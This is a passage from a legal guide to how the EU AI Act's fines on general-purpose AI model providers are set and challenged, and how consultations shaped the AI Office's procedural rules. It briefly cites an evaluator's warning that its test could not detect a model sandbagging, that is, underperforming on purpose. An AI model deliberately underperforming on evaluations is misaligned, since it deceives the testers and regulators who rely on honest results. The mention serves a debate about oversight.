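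If the Commission tried to fine Birch's provider by the day, the provider would have a good case. In *Könecke* (1984), the Court of Justice held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. A passing reference in a rule on time limits does not meet that standard. In practice, a provider that refuses to give access to its model risks a fine, but the amount does not rise automatically with each day it refuses.

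## Setting the fine and challenging it in court

If the Commission still considers that the provider broke the rules after reading its reply, it may fine the provider under Article 101 of the AI Act. The article sets the conditions for a fine and a maximum amount. Within that limit, the Commission has broad discretion over the amount, and the EU courts can change it.

### Conduct the Commission can fine

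In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 101 lists four kinds of conduct. For Birch's provider, they could look like this:

- **Infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act.** The provider never assessed whether Birch could help hackers.
- **Not answering a request for information, or answering incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly.** The provider told the Commission that ten employees could copy Birch's weights, when fifty could.
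- **Not complying with a measure requested under Article 93.** The provider kept selling Birch after the Commission had requested its withdrawal.
- **Not giving access for an evaluation.** The deadline passed and the testers still had no working account.

In each case the Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Act does not define either word, but the Commission has already applied the same test under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) fined the social network X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, running an advertising archive that was hard to search, and obstructing researchers' access to data.

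X argued that the rules were vague, that no case law or guidance existed, and that it had acted in good faith. The Commission replied that X's owners were large companies with compliance experience and access to legal advice, so they "could not have been unaware" of the infringements. A company has to work out its new duties before they apply, and a favourable audit report did not change the Commission's conclusion.

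A GPAI provider would find it harder to argue that it lacked guidance, because the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines have been available since July 2025. The argument is stronger for tests of unreleased models, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to them. Even then, a legal opinion would probably not prevent a fine. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that mistaken legal advice that its conduct was lawful did not protect a company from a fine. Real uncertainty about the law is more likely to reduce a fine than prevent it.

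### The cap

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €0.3 million | €15 million | 150% |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
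| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |
| €400 billion | €12 billion | €12 billion | 3% |

Turnover means sales, so a provider that loses money every year has the same cap as a profitable one with the same sales. In the X case the Commission used turnover from the financial year before its decision, not the year of the infringement. This can raise the cap for fast-growing companies such as AI developers. If Birch's provider has sales of €2 billion in the year it breaks the rules and €6 billion in the year before the decision, its cap rises from €60 million to €180 million.

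It is unclear whether the 3% cap applies to each infringement or to all of them together. Under the DSA, "the fine" for "the infringement" may not exceed 6% of turnover, and the Commission applied that limit separately to each of X's three infringements. Article 101 of the AI Act allows "fines not exceeding 3%", in the plural. A provider accused of four breaches could argue that this wording limits the total to 3%, while the Commission would probably follow its DSA practice and claim the power to fine the provider up to 12%.

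#### Where the 7% figure comes from

*Article 99 Penalties* explains that the cap of 7% of turnover or €35 million applies to practices the Act bans outright, such as harmful manipulation. Article 99 covers AI systems, but some press reports give this cap as the maximum for GPAI providers.

A company that makes both a model and a chatbot can still face the 7% cap over the chatbot. The Digital Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, lets the AI Office impose fines over the AI systems it supervises on the Article 99 scale. The maximum is 7% of turnover for banned practices and 3% for most other breaches. For incorrect information it is 1% or €7.5 million, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*. A company can therefore be fined up to 1% of its turnover for a false answer about its chatbot, but up to 3% for a false answer about the model inside it.

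OpenAI can also be fined under a third set of rules, the DSA, by up to 6% of its global revenue. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026, and the company has until the end of December to meet the extra duties (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). Under a recital in the Omnibus, authorities that penalise AI systems for the same conduct should take each other's fines into account so that the total stays proportionate.

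### Whose turnover counts

Suppose Birch's provider is a subsidiary with a turnover of €200 million, and its parent group has a turnover of €40 billion. The cap on the fine is €15 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts, but €1.2 billion if the group's turnover counts.

The DSA settles this question by borrowing the definition of turnover from EU merger law, which adds up the sales of companies under common control. The Commission relied on that definition to reject X's argument that only its Irish subsidiary was relevant. It counted everything in the "single economic unit ultimately controlled by Mr. Elon Musk" and held Musk and three companies jointly liable. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) traces this approach to competition cases, in which a parent that owns all of a company's shares is presumed to control its conduct.

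The AI Act has no such definition. Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers", and the Act defines a provider as a person or body, not as a group. The Omnibus makes the Commission's position harder to defend, because its new Article 75 mentions "providers forming part of the same undertaking". In EU competition law, an undertaking can be a whole group, so the legislators seem to have distinguished the provider from its group.

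The Court of Justice might accept a cap based on the whole group's turnover, because otherwise a large company could lower its cap by releasing models through a subsidiary with few sales. Article 101 also requires fines to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. In *ILVA* (2025), a data protection case, the Court held that the size of the whole undertaking matters when an authority assesses whether a fine is dissuasive. However, it was interpreting a law that uses the word "undertaking", which Article 101 does not.

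If the Court limited the cap to the provider's own sales, the group's wealth could still lead to a fine near that cap. The issue would come up quickly in a case against xAI, since X.AI Holdings is one of the companies the Commission held liable in the X case and SpaceX now owns xAI.

### No special cap for small providers

Under Article 99, the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company is the lower, not the higher, of the percentage and the fixed amount. The Omnibus extended this relief to small mid-caps, which are somewhat too large to count as small or medium-sized, except in fines for banned practices. But the relief covers only fines "referred to in this Article", as the copy by Hannes Snellman shows, and the Omnibus left Article 101 unchanged.

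Suppose a small mid-cap with sales of €100 million sells its own model and a chatbot built on it. Its maximum fine is €3 million for most breaches involving the chatbot, but €15 million for a missing document about the model.

Mostly large companies develop models with systemic risk, but a start-up can count as a GPAI provider if it trains a model above the lower threshold of 10^23 operations or substantially modifies someone else's model. The legislators may have assumed that only large companies would develop GPAI models. For a start-up with sales of €10 million, the maximum fine of €15 million is a year and a half's revenue.

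Such a company has to rely on proportionality, which Article 101 requires the Commission to respect. A court would be unlikely to uphold a €15 million fine against a start-up that published its training summary three months late. But proportionality helps only after the Commission has set an amount, and it gives the company no figure to plan with.

### From the cap to an amount

Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, together with proportionality, appropriateness and any commitments the provider has made. The list for AI systems in Article 99 is longer and also includes cooperation with the authorities and earlier offences. A GPAI provider can still argue that it cooperated, but the Commission has no express duty to lower the fine for that.

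The Commission has not published a method for calculating a fine from these factors, and the Procedural Regulation does not contain one. Under its 2006 guidelines for competition cases, the Commission takes a share of the company's sales of the product concerned, multiplies it by the number of years the infringement lasted, and then adjusts the result. A company can use these guidelines to estimate its fine in advance.

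The DSA has no such guidelines either. In the X decision, the European Commission relied by analogy on competition case law, which only requires it to state clearly which factors it considered. It would probably set a fine under Article 101 in the same way, so its reasoning about X is the best available guide.

#### Nature

The Commission rated the misleading checkmarks "particularly serious" because they broke an express prohibition and directly harmed users. It rated the other two infringements "at least serious" because they harmed researchers and supervisors directly but users only indirectly. The fines differed little, at €45 million for the checkmarks, €35 million for the advertising archive and €40 million for the obstacles to research.

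Failing to protect Birch's weights from theft would probably count as more serious than submitting paperwork late. But giving the Commission a false answer could also lead to a large fine. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for providing incorrect or misleading information during the review of its takeover of WhatsApp.

#### Gravity

The Commission considered X's reach of 109 million monthly users in the EU, more than twice the threshold for a "very large" platform. It also considered what X could have earned from the infringements and how large a fine was needed to deter a group of that size. X objected that any very large platform would have many users. The Commission replied that a service with more users has to take more care.

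A model's reach is harder to measure, because people may use it through hundreds of other companies' products. The number of users is also a poor guide to systemic risks, since Birch could have few customers and still help one of them shut down a hospital.

#### Duration

X's infringements had lasted at least 27 months, counted from the day the duties began to apply to X, and the Commission called this a medium duration. If Birch's provider has not published a training summary since the model's release in September 2025, the Commission could count from then. The provider would object that the Commission had no power to fine during the first 11 months, and OpenAI and Anthropic could raise a similar objection about their incidents.

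#### Mitigating circumstances

The Commission found no aggravating circumstances in the X case. Repetition did not arise because this was the first decision to find an infringement under the DSA. The Commission treated that fact and the newness of the law as mitigating. The first provider that it fines under the AI Act can ask for the same reduction, but later providers will have a weaker argument.

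#### Commitments and the Code of Practice

When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account commitments it has made binding under Article 93 and those the provider has made in a code of practice. Article 101 does not state whether these commitments raise or lower the fine. The natural reading is that a provider that kept most of its commitments and fell short on one would get a lower fine.

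Signing the Code can also count against a company. A signatory that promised independent evaluators access and then refused it would struggle to claim it did not know what was expected, so its signature would help the Commission prove intent. Meta did not sign, so it could not claim credit for commitments under the Code, but nothing in Article 101 increases a fine because a company did not sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and could claim credit only for that.

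### How the Commission has fined companies under other digital laws

Earlier cases give a rough idea of how long a fine takes and how large it is likely to be. The DSA caps fines at 6% of turnover, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) caps them at 10% for a first infringement.

| Company and law | Proceedings opened | Fine announced | Months | Amount | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
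| X, DSA | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | Almost 24 | €120 million | Not public |
| Apple, DMA | 25 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 13 | €500 million | 1.4% |
| Meta, DMA | 25 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 13 | €200 million | 1.3% |
| AliExpress, DSA | 14 March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 | €550 million | About 7% |
| Google, DMA | Probably 25 March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 | €890 million | Under 3% |

The shares for Apple, Meta, AliExpress and Google are estimates based on their groups' published revenue. The AliExpress share is based on the assumption that the turnover of its parent, Alibaba, counts. The Google share is based on Alphabet's 2024 revenue, which has since grown, so the true share is lower. The amounts for AliExpress and Google come from The Irish Times and Soares. The opening date for Google is based on the assumption that the fine ended one of the investigations the Commission began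 in March 2024.

The Commission blacked out X's turnover in its decision, but stated that the three fines together stayed within 6% of the turnover of X Holdings, one of the companies in X's chain of ownership. X Holdings' turnover must therefore have been at least €2 billion.

The longest stage of the X investigation came between the preliminary findings and the decision. The Commission sent its first formal request for information in October 2023, opened proceedings two months later, and issued preliminary findings on 12 July 2024. It then took almost 17 months to adopt the decision. Over the whole investigation, it sent X at least six requests for information.

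Even fairly large fines were far below the maximum. In the four cases where an estimate is possible, the fine was between about 0.13% and 0.43% of the group's turnover. For a GPAI provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the same range would give a fine of €13 million to €43 million, while the cap would be €300 million. This is only a rough guide, because a dangerous model could cause much greater harm than an unfair app store.

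In its DSA decision, the Commission fined X, ordered it to end the infringements, gave it 90 working days to fix the checkmarks, and threatened periodic penalty payments if it did not. Article 101 provides only for a fine, so the Commission would have to request a separate measure under Article 93 to make a GPAI provider change its practices.

The public could also learn less about fines on model providers, because Article 101 does not require the Commission to publish them. The Omnibus does require the AI Office to publish its fines for AI systems, with the names of the companies. The Commission did not publish the X decision until May 2026, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026), months after a committee of the US House of Representatives had released it.

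#### No fines under Article 101 so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had not fined any provider under Article 101 or announced proceedings that could lead to a fine. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2027, the later date that Bloomberg's sources gave, and takes 13 to 28 months, as in the cases above, it would reach a decision between February 2028 and May 2029.

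### Challenging a fine

A provider can ask the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts in Luxembourg, to annul the decision. It has two months from the day it is notified of the decision, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

X's challenges are dated 16 February 2026, which would have been the last day to file if X received the decision on the day the Commission adopted it. Heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases, one by X's Irish company and X Holdings, one by X.AI Holdings and one by Musk himself. They are the first court challenges to a fine under the DSA, according to ADF International's *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026), a press release from an advocacy group that supports X's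 case. The judgment could show how much explanation the judges expect when the Commission has not published a method for setting fines.

#### What the judges can do

Article 101(5) gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can replace the Commission's assessment of the amount with their own and cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A court could therefore agree that a provider broke the law but still reduce its fine, for instance because the Commission had overstated how long the infringement lasted. For most other Commission decisions, the courts can only check whether the decision is legal and annul it if it is not.

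EU courts can raise a fine on appeal but rarely do. In 2007 the EU's lower court raised a fine on the chemical company BASF from €34.97 million to €35.02 million. A provider that appeals runs a small risk of a higher fine and may get a large reduction.

The judges' power to change the amount of a fine does not extend to the Commission's other decisions about models. If the Commission both fined Birch's provider and restricted Birch, the judges could halve the fine, but they could only uphold the restriction or annul all or part of it.

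Judges would probably decide for themselves whether Article 55 covers tests before release, since that is a question of law. They would normally give the Commission some latitude on whether Birch's safeguards were adequate, but would still check that its evidence was accurate and supported its conclusion. Providers that dispute a technical test should therefore put their best evidence into the written reply to the preliminary findings, rather than save it for court.

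#### Payment during an appeal

An appeal does not suspend a fine. X had three months to pay its €120 million fine, after which interest would run at the European Central Bank's main rate plus 3.5 percentage points. The main rate was 2.15% in December 2025, so the interest would be about €6.8 million a year.

A company that goes to court can avoid this in two ways. It can pay provisionally and get the money back with interest if it wins, or it can provide a financial guarantee, usually from a bank. A guarantee lets the company keep its cash during the case, but the bank charges for it.

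A company that can afford neither may ask the court's president to suspend the payment. It must show that paying would cause serious and irreparable harm, and the EU courts rarely treat financial loss as irreparable, because money can be repaid. The start-up with sales of €10 million might succeed if a €15 million fine would bankrupt it before the judgment.

#### Collecting from companies outside the EU

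If a company does not pay, the Commission can enforce the fine through member states' courts under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. This works against a company with offices, bank accounts or customers' payments in the EU. X's Irish subsidiary, for example, is jointly liable for the company's entire €120 million fine.

A fine is harder to enforce against a provider that has only an authorised representative in the EU. Article 101 allows fines on providers and does not mention representatives, so the Commission probably could not make the representative pay. A developer in Asia that publishes a model's weights for free might have nothing in the EU for a court to seize.

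## Public consultations: how to take part and what they changed

The AI Act leaves many procedural details to the Commission, which usually asks outsiders for comments before it settles them. For example, the Commission first proposed giving providers 14 days to answer preliminary findings, and raised this to 21 after public feedback. Companies, advocacy groups and professional associations can try to influence such rules, but they rarely find out whether they succeeded.

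### Ways to take part

| Form | Who can take part | How long it lasts | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on a draft implementing act | Anyone | Four weeks | Binding rules, within the limits of the AI Act |
| Targeted consultation | Mainly companies and specialists | Usually four to seven weeks | Guidelines, templates and the starting point for a code |
| Drafting of a code of practice | People and organisations that register | About nine months for the first Code | The commitments that companies sign |
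| Signatory Taskforce | Companies that signed the Code | Ongoing | How the companies and the AI Office apply the Code |
| Expert workshop | Specialists | A single event | Later guidance |

The Code of Practice began with a targeted consultation, which also collected views on the template for the summary of training content. Respondents had to fill in an online form in English within seven weeks, by 18 September 2024, according to the instructions reproduced in the reply from Homo Digitalis (2024), a Greek digital rights organisation. The Commission received almost 430 submissions (European Commission, *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work*, 2024).

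In spring 2025 the Commission consulted on its guidelines for GPAI providers. Its working paper proposed presuming that a model was general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^22 operations and could generate text or images. The forum post *The EU is asking for feedback on frontier AI regulation* goes through the paper's examples, in which a text model trained with 10^23 operations on broad web data would count, but a speech-only model of the same size would not. The final guidelines raised the threshold to 10^23 and treated speech like text. The higher threshold helped small developers, while makers of large speech models lost their exemption. Both changes followed the consultation, but that alone does not show who brought them about.

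Respondents seldom learn whose arguments influenced the outcome. Under the rules of a consultation on high-risk AI systems, reproduced by the digital rights organisation Access Now, the Commission may publish every contribution, but it summarises the results in aggregate and does not quote respondents directly. The Commission was somewhat more open after consulting on the AI Act's bans and its definition of an AI system. It published an analysis of the replies by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, according to MLex's *Stakeholder inputs on AI Act's bans, AI definition released by EU Commission* (2025). The Commission does not appear to have done the same for the Procedural Regulation.

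Companies that signed the Code can use the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to discuss how to interpret the Code between formal reviews. Meta did not sign, so it is not a member.

The AI Office also invites specialists to workshops. A workshop in July 2026 covered the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators of models with systemic risk should have. The Office published the workshop report as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In August, the Commission sent guidance on outside evaluation with its safety questions. That guidance probably drew on the workshop, since it covered the same subject and came the following month.

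### The committee vote

After public feedback on a draft implementing act, the Commission revises the draft and puts it to the Artificial Intelligence Committee before adopting it. Each member state has one representative on the committee, and a Commission official chairs it but does not vote. The draft passes if at least 15 of the 27 countries support it and they represent at least 65% of the EU's population, so abstaining has the same effect on this count as voting against. If a majority of that size opposes the draft, the Commission cannot adopt it in that form. If neither side reaches that majority, the Commission can usually adopt it.

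National officials also see the plans before the public does. *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that officials would discuss the enforcement procedures on 15 December 2025, almost three months before the Commission published a draft.

The committee's work is less visible than the public feedback. An EU register lists its agendas and voting results, but the minutes do not record what each country argued. The final Procedural Regulation states that it accords with the committee's opinion, so the required majority backed it, but it gives neither the date of the vote nor the tally. A change between the draft and the final text may therefore have come from a national ministry, even if a public submission asked for the same thing.

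### The draft Procedural Regulation and its critics

The Commission published the draft, Ares(2026)2709234, on 12 March 2026 and accepted feedback until midnight on 9 April. According to PPC Land (2026), the draft carried a disclaimer that it contained only the preliminary views of Commission staff. The Commission planned to adopt the regulation by the end of June but adopted it on 20 July. The regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers it was meant to support.

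PPC Land reported that five submissions had appeared on the Commission's website by 13 March. The final regulation does not give the total number of submissions, and its recitals do not mention the feedback.

Published submissions from five organisations cover a wide range of interests:

- CCIA Europe, the technology companies' trade association
- BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM
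- AI & Partners, a business association in the Netherlands, which commented on the day the draft came out
- the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from AI, for which Uuk wrote the submission
- the Actuarial Association of Europe, whose members build on GPAI models in insurance and pensions.

None of them is a university or a research institute. The views of professional model testers appear mainly in Uuk's submission, which cites their published work.

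#### Industry

The two large industry associations mainly wanted to limit what the Commission can see. BSA asked the Commission to drop access to source code, model weights and everything that a provider's employees can use. It argued that other rules already require developers to guard the weights closely, and that an EU demand for them could encourage governments with weaker legal safeguards to do the same. BSA suggested that testers use an API that logs their access, or secure facilities that the provider controls.

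CCIA Europe accepted that testers may sometimes need more than an API but wanted further access only as a last resort. Much of its submission concerned the outside experts. It pointed out that the draft gave providers no formal way to object to an expert and did not stop one expert from testing several competitors' models. Such an expert might leak one company's secrets to another, even unintentionally.

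AI & Partners objected to employee-level access as an "inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", because companies give their staff very different levels of access. It asked instead for access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". It also cited the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter, since a provider could not contest the terms before it had to comply.

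#### Civil society and researchers

Uuk supported the broad access powers and cited a test of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. METR had warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have performed badly on purpose without METR noticing. METR also had limited information about the model. The case is good evidence that outside testers need more than the access a customer gets, but weaker evidence that they need the model's weights, because Uuk attributes the problem to METR's lack of access to the model's internal reasoning.

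Uuk wanted stricter rules on conflicts of interest from 2 August 2028. Until then, people would be able to move from AI companies into testing without any restriction based on their past jobs. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude them. The transition would help the Commission recruit from a very small field, but it would also let some testers examine companies that had recently employed them.

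#### Downstream users

In its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026), the Actuarial Association of Europe called for effective scrutiny of general-purpose AI models, because actuaries remain professionally responsible for decisions they make using these models. It asked for experts with strong statistical skills and experience in validating models.

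The actuaries also gave the best argument against switching off logs. They said inspectors in other fields normally keep a record of what they did, and that without one the Commission might struggle to justify a later measure against the provider. CCIA Europe argued instead that switching off logs could cause difficulties for companies, because other regulators may require them to keep logs.

### The draft and the final text compared

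PPC Land and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describe or quote the main provisions of the draft, and the submissions quote others. The final wording comes from the regulation the European Commission published. The Commission has not explained any of the changes, so the submissions' influence can only be inferred, most strongly where the final text adopts a specific idea from one of them.

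| Point | Draft, 12 March | Final text, 20 July | Did a submission ask for it? | Sign of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days | CCIA Europe asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases | Likely |
| Limit on access | A list of kinds of access, with no stated limit | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" | CCIA Europe, BSA, AI & Partners and the Actuarial Association of Europe asked for a limit | Likely |
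| Employee-level access | Last item in the list | Access "may include but is not limited to" this level | No. BSA and AI & Partners wanted it out | None |
| Technical minimums | Absent from both accounts of the draft | The decision may set minimums for performance, latency and throughput | No | None |
| Speed of access | "Timely and effective", as Digital Watch puts it | "Without undue delay" and within a time limit set in the decision | CCIA Europe asked for a stated period | Possible, but the Act already required one |
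| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to "disable" it | CCIA Europe and BSA asked for deletion of the rule, the Actuarial Association of Europe for a narrower one | Likely |
| Selection of experts | An open and transparent procedure, with exceptions | A call for expressions of interest with published criteria, and a possible standing list | CCIA Europe asked for open public procurement | Weak |
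| Objections to experts | No procedure | Provider may submit reasoned observations | CCIA Europe asked for a right to object | Strong |
| Experts' interests | No declaration | Each expert makes a declaration of interest | Uuk asked for one | Strong |
| Experts' data security | Commission must "take into account" security protocols | Commission must "take into account and assess" them | CCIA Europe asked for verification | Strong |
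| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | "By decision", without "at any time" | CCIA Europe and the Actuarial Association of Europe asked for real limits | Likely, but with little effect |
| Live data from a provider | Commission defines the method | Commission may first invite the provider to propose other methods | CCIA Europe asked for consultation | Strong |

#### Experts

Critics of the draft had the most success with the rules on experts. Uuk pointed out that one of the Commission's own regulations requires members of the Scientific Panel to declare their interests. The final text cites that regulation and requires the same declaration from experts. CCIA Europe complained that the draft disregarded Article 78(2) of the Act, and the final text applies that article to experts.

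The final text also lets the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt, though Uuk had asked that the Commission be required to do so. The text adds previous appointments by the Commission, which neither account of the draft mentions, to the factors for judging an expert's independence. This addition may respond to CCIA Europe's worry about one expert testing several competitors' models, because earlier appointments show whose models an expert has already seen.

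The clause on dismissing experts contains a wrong cross-reference, probably because the drafters inserted a paragraph at a late stage, perhaps the one on Article 78(2), and forgot to update the reference.

#### Access

The new limit on access is looser than critics wanted. BSA, AI & Partners and the actuaries had all used the words "necessary and proportionate", but the Commission wrote "appropriate". A provider could argue that access to weights is appropriate for a hacking test but not necessary, because an API would be enough. This argument is slightly supported by another part of the final text, which refers to the elements of the model "necessary" for the evaluation.

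CCIA Europe had complained that the draft seemed to imply that its list of kinds of access was not exhaustive. The Commission made this explicit in the final text, which gives employee-level access as an example and allows testers to ask for more.

None of the five respondents asked for the rule on technical minimums. It prevents providers from giving access that is too slow to be useful, so the idea may have come from the AI Office's technical staff or a national authority. Uuk wanted the regulation to ensure that testers have enough time, and the new rule partly serves the same purpose, because testers with a faster connection can do more in a given period.

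#### Logging, replies and closed cases

The logging rule originally told providers to "disable and remove" their logging, which might have forced them to strip software out of their systems and rebuild it later. With "and remove" deleted, a provider only has to switch the logging off, and can switch it on again when the test ends. The provider still has no record of what the testers did, which was the main objection of all three critics.

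The new reply period of 21 days is halfway between the draft's 14 days and the four weeks that CCIA Europe requested. This looks like a compromise, though member states may have proposed the same figure.

The final text makes almost no substantive change to the rule on closed cases. The actuaries asked for a time limit or for grounds based on the provider's own conduct, and the text includes neither.

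### Requests that the Commission did not grant

| Request | Who asked | What the final text does |
|---|---|---|
| No access to model weights or source code | BSA | Allows both |
| Infrastructure access only where the provider owns or controls the servers | BSA | Sets no such limit |
| A structured dialogue before every request for access | BSA | Does not require one |
| An oral hearing and an independent hearing officer | BSA | Provides only for written replies |
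| Exceptions to the 50-page limit | CCIA Europe | Provides none |
| No testers appointed directly from the Scientific Panel | CCIA Europe | Allows direct appointment |
| More than a week to object to disclosure of confidential information | CCIA Europe | Keeps one week |
| No interim measures | CCIA Europe | Keeps them |
| Interim measures after proceedings open | Uuk | Allows them only before |
| A pause in the limitation period instead of a restart | CCIA Europe | Restarts the period |
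| Specific criteria for experts' technical skills | Actuarial Association of Europe, Uuk | Adds none to the general ones in the Act |
| A 12-month ban on experts joining a provider after their work | Uuk | Contains no ban |
| Confidentiality for the identity of complainants | Uuk | Contains no specific rule |
| Grounds and maximum amounts for periodic penalty payments | Uuk | Mentions the payments only in the time limits |
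| Published summaries of evaluations | Uuk | Contains no duty to publish |
| A way for researchers and civil society to submit evidence in a case | Uuk | Creates none |

The Commission rejected the limits on access that industry cared about most, as well as civil society's requests for more openness. The public will therefore depend on the Commission's willingness to publish what it finds when it tests a model.

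Some refusals have a plausible legal explanation. An implementing act can only fill in details, and a new financial penalty goes beyond that, so the Commission had good reason not to set rules for periodic penalty payments. That does not explain why it kept interim measures, whose basis in the Act is also doubtful.

It is harder to explain why the Commission did not protect complainants' identities. Uuk argued that a company that depends on a model risks higher prices, worse access or the loss of its contract if it complains about the supplier. The Commission could have made confidentiality the default and required a reasoned decision before any disclosure, as Uuk proposed, without needing any new power.

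BSA's question about infrastructure also remains open. BSA pointed out that a published model may run in thousands of places its developer does not control, and suggested a separate procedure for approaching the hosting company. The Commission could not easily have created one, because Article 92 concerns providers, but it could have stated that a provider need only give access to the servers it controls.

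The Commission seems to have kept its view on limitation periods. A new draft of procedural rules for the AI Office appeared in October 2026. Under this draft, six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The Procedural Regulation names four such steps.

### The dispute over fundamental rights in the Code

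Public participation in the Code of Practice works differently, because independent experts write the Code and the Commission then decides whether it is adequate. PPC Land reported that nearly 1,000 participants were involved in the first Code. They commented on successive drafts, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions three rounds of feedback. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final version, which came out about ten weeks late, on 10 July.

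The biggest argument was over which systemic risks every signatory would have to assess. ALLAI (2024), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, asked the drafters in December 2024 to add "broad impact on (a) fundamental right(s)" to the list, along with several other risks, including job losses and environmental damage. Under the third draft, of March 2025, companies could choose whether to consider risks to fundamental rights. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe told Euronews (2025) that the draft confirmed fears that dealing with the most serious of these risks would remain optional.

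Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act then protested in a letter to Virkkunen, arguing that a voluntary code could not narrow a law that the Parliament and the member states had agreed. The Act's text strongly supported them, because its definition of systemic risk expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights.

Critics also questioned who was writing the rules. *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice* (Bryson, 2025) described a concern that the process was a "Trojan Horse" that let people with ties to AI companies bypass the EU's normal lawmaking. The Act allows the AI Office to invite providers to help draw up codes, so their involvement is not in itself irregular. The concern is more serious where the resulting code departs from the Act, as the lawmakers said it did.

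The final Code is a compromise. It names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights are not on that list, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks and consider effects on fundamental rights when they do. Suppose customers use Birch to summarise job applications, and it consistently plays down the experience of older applicants. Birch's provider must consider whether this could be a systemic risk. If it concludes that the effect is too small or too local to be one, it need not carry out the full analysis always required for cyberattacks.

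The lawmakers' protest probably contributed to the stronger wording, since it concerned this point and came between the third draft and the final version. But civil society had raised the same objection for months, and the drafters did not say who persuaded them. Since the Act takes precedence over the Code, the Commission could still bring a case under Article 55 if Birch's provider wrongly dismissed a systemic risk to fundamental rights.

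News Media Europe, which represents publishers, made a separate complaint about copyright, telling Euronews that the law requires companies to achieve lawful access and that promising "best efforts" was not enough. The final copyright chapter commits signatories to copying only lawfully accessible content, though the publishers cannot show that their complaint led to this wording.

### Writing a useful submission

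A submission is easier to act on if it names the article and gives the exact change in wording, because officials who agree can copy it straight into the text. BSA, for instance, asked the Commission to replace "modify system state" with "inspect system state". The Commission did not make that change because it wanted testers to be able to modify the system.

Proposing a fallback also helps, because it gives officials a compromise to accept if they won't delete a rule. CCIA Europe first asked the Commission to delete the rule on live data, then suggested consulting providers about the method if the rule stayed. The Commission took up the second suggestion.

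Existing EU rules are a good basis for requests, because the Commission has already accepted them elsewhere. Uuk's request for declarations of interest is the best example. A request also needs to fit the type of text, because a comment on an implementing act cannot change a duty or maximum fine that the Act itself sets. Anyone seeking a lower maximum fine for small GPAI providers has to persuade the European Parliament and the member states.

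Suppose the medical software firm that complained about Birch wants better protection for complainants. It could write that complainants "need stronger safeguards", which would give the Commission little to work with. A more useful submission would make these points in a page or two:

1. **The gap.** Article 9 protects business secrets but has no specific rule on the identity of a complainant.
2. **The evidence.** The firm's product runs entirely on Birch, and switching to another model would take nine months because of new safety tests.
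3. **The proposed text.** "The identity of a complainant shall be treated as confidential information."
4. **The fallback.** If the Commission needs to disclose the name, it warns the complainant at least four weeks in advance.
5. **The benefit to the Commission.** More companies would report breaches that the AI Office cannot see for itself.

The Commission often lacks evidence more than anything else. Large associations can supply legal arguments, but only a company that uses a model knows how long its supplier takes to answer a question. A short submission can be enough to report this. The Actuarial Association of Europe's submission was about two pages long.

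Respondents should leave out anything confidential, since the Commission may publish the whole submission. For example, a provider that opposes access to its servers should not describe how it secures them. A downstream company that fears retaliation from its supplier could ask its trade association to describe the problem without naming the company.

The feedback period for the Procedural Regulation lasted only four weeks, so an association that needs its members' approval has to start work before the draft appears. It can write to its national ministry as soon as it hears that the Commission is preparing an act, because governments discuss the plans early. It should write again after the feedback period closes, while the Commission is revising the draft and before the member states vote.

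## Judging whether enforcement works

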